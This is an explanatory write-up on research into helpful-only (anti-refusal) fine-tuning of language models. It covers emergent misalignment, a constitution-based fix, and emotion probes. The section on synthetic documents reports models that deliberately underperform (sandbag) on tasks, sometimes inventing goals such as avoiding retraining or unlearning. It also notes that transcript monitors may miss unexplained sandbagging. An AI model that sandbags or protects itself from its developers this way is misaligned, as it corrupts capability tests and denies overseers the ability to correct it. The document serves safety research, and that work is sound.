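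The amount of misalignment depended on which model had written the harmful training answers. The researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on answers to the same requests, each written by a different model, and used both helpful-only models and jailbroken HHH models as sources. They kept only answers that a judge considered harmful. If the judge was right, all three copies learned to comply with the same requests, but they became misaligned to different degrees. The most likely explanation is that the assistant came across differently in each set of answers, which would fit the persona account and the informal finding that eager answers cause more misalignment than neutral ones. The answers may also have differed in length, quality or harmfulness. One author called these experiments "pretty cursory" and concluded only that the source of the data probably matters.

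Sosis and colleagues also trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless math conversations. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. They had probably learned from their pretraining data how an assistant refuses. This may also explain the refusals that remained in OpenAI's helpful-only o3-mini. A developer who leaves out safety training may therefore still have to train against refusals.

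In the researchers' experiments, anti-refusal training often made base models more misaligned than HHH models, which is another problem for the erosion account. Perhaps an HHH model already has a stable, decent character that harmful examples only partly change, while a base model has to infer the assistant's character mostly from those examples. Base models might also give more misaligned answers before the training, so a fair comparison would measure how much each model changed. Drake and Eberstadt found the opposite in their experiment with insecure code, where the base model became less misaligned than the chat version. Still, Sosis and colleagues' result gives developers a reason not to assume that starting from a base model causes less misalignment.

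### Training on a description of the character

OpenAI suggests predicting how fine-tuning will generalize by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task. For anti-refusal training, the answer is unclear, because a criminal, a frightened servant and an indifferent clerk would all answer harmful requests. So would someone testing a model's dangerous abilities, who has a legitimate reason to answer them. If the training examples don't indicate which of these the assistant is, the model may adopt a character that the developer would not have chosen.

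Sosis and colleagues tried to settle the matter by writing a constitution for an assistant that complies with harmful requests but still has a coherent, well-behaved character. Khursheed and colleagues also used a constitution, but to strengthen refusal.

The researchers tested two ways of teaching the models the constitution. In the simpler one, they added conversations about the constitution to the anti-refusal and math data. A judge model then rewarded answers that followed the constitution during reinforcement learning. In the longer one, they also trained the models, between the supervised stage and reinforcement learning, on synthetic documents based on the constitution.

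Both versions reduced emergent misalignment and regret compared with anti-refusal training alone, and the models still complied with most harmful requests. The models also became better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, and the Qwen models became less censored. The constitution explicitly covered both behaviors. Sosis and colleagues acknowledge that they had to specify such behaviors one by one because no simple description of a helpful-only assistant produced them all.

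Specifying a behavior did not always produce it, and the models still often supported users' delusions despite training meant to prevent this. Perhaps the many examples of compliance taught the models to accept whatever a user says, and the constitution's instructions were too weak to counteract them. This fault may not matter when an evaluator asks a model to write an exploit, but it does matter when the evaluator asks whether a flawed attack plan would work.

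Helpful-only training also made many models colder. In tests where users mentioned a breakup or a bereavement and then asked about something else, HHH models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, but many helpful-only models answered the question and ignored the distress. A system prompt that emphasized compassion partly restored the sympathy in the Haiku model trained on documents. A misalignment score is unlikely to capture this change, which is a loss of warmth rather than malice.

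The longer training seems to have changed how Haiku reasoned about its own behavior. After the simpler training, Haiku often cited the constitution in its reasoning or reminded itself that there was "no reason to refuse" a harmful request. After training on the documents, it almost never mentioned the constitution in its reasoning but still behaved as the constitution described. The judge saw only the answers, so it did not directly reward either style of reasoning. The character was still incomplete, because Haiku often described itself as HHH when asked which kind of training it had received.

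A helpful-only model might comply calmly while something like guilt or desperation builds up inside it. Sosis and colleagues tested their Qwen3-30B-A3B models for this with probes they had trained on short stories about different emotions. They compared answers to pairs of questions that differed only in whether the user added a harmful purpose. Harmful requests raised the readings for guilt and desperation, but these usually stayed below the readings for positive states such as calm. The researchers conclude that the training was probably not hiding strong negative emotions. However, the raw readings varied greatly between layers, so comparing calm with guilt is less reliable than comparing the same emotion's readings on harmless and harmful requests.

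### Synthetic documents and deliberate underperformance

Training on synthetic documents made the character more consistent but also made the models sandbag significantly more often than HHH models or the other helpful-only models. When the system prompt gave them a goal, they reasoned that completing the arithmetic would interfere with it. Sometimes they underperformed without an assigned goal and cited an invented one in their reasoning, such as being deployed or preventing unlearning (the removal of something they had learned).

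When the developer has assigned a goal, a model that has learned to put its instructions first might sandbag out of obedience, doing worse on arithmetic to carry them out. But obedience can't explain why models invented goals that nobody had given them. A model that underperforms to avoid retraining is protecting itself from its developers, and many researchers would call that misalignment even if the same model gives harmless answers to questions about ruling the world. Sosis and colleagues do not identify the cause, but the synthetic documents may have taught the models ideas about AI systems and training that the constitution did not intend.

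Deliberately failing tasks is a particularly serious fault in a model built for capability tests. If a model can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks but deliberately fails every task in a quarter of its runs, it will average only 60%.

Anthropic checked for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of four versions of Claude Opus 4.6, one of them helpful-only, according to a description quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Reading transcripts can catch a model that explains its sandbagging in its reasoning, as the models trained on synthetic documents did, but is less likely to catch one that makes plausible mistakes without explaining them.

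### How far misalignment is avoidable

Sosis and colleagues conclude that helpful-only training does not necessarily cause misalignment, and their results support this for emergent misalignment as researchers usually measure it. The models with a constitution also received the anti-refusal data and still complied with most harmful requests, yet they were less misaligned than models trained on that data and math alone. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from leaving more refusals in place.

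It is less clear whether the improvement extends to behavior, because conversations about a model's character resemble the questions researchers use to detect misalignment. Training on them may improve a model's answers about power without making it any less likely to misuse power. The models also showed more misalignment when they answered without reasoning first, and the study's main results all come from models that reasoned. Some of the improvement may depend on the model being able to recall its character before it answers.

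The researchers checked whether the training had only hidden the misalignment. They had the models respond to harmful requests and then asked them questions about power. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned after answering harmfully, but much less so than other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently. These results make hidden misalignment less likely but don't rule it out, since the triggers in *Conditional misalignment* were far from obvious.

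The persona account could explain the improvement. Like inoculation prompting, a constitution gives the model an explanation other than malice for the harmful answers in its training data. But the constitution also describes good behavior directly, so it may work simply as a new round of alignment training. To test which account is right, researchers could train one model on a constitution that only explains why the assistant complies, and another on a constitution that also tells it not to seek power or harm users unprompted. If the explanation alone reduced misalignment, the main problem would be the character implied by the harmful answers. If only the fuller constitution helped, anti-refusal training would still be causing misalignment, and the added guidance on good behavior would be correcting it.
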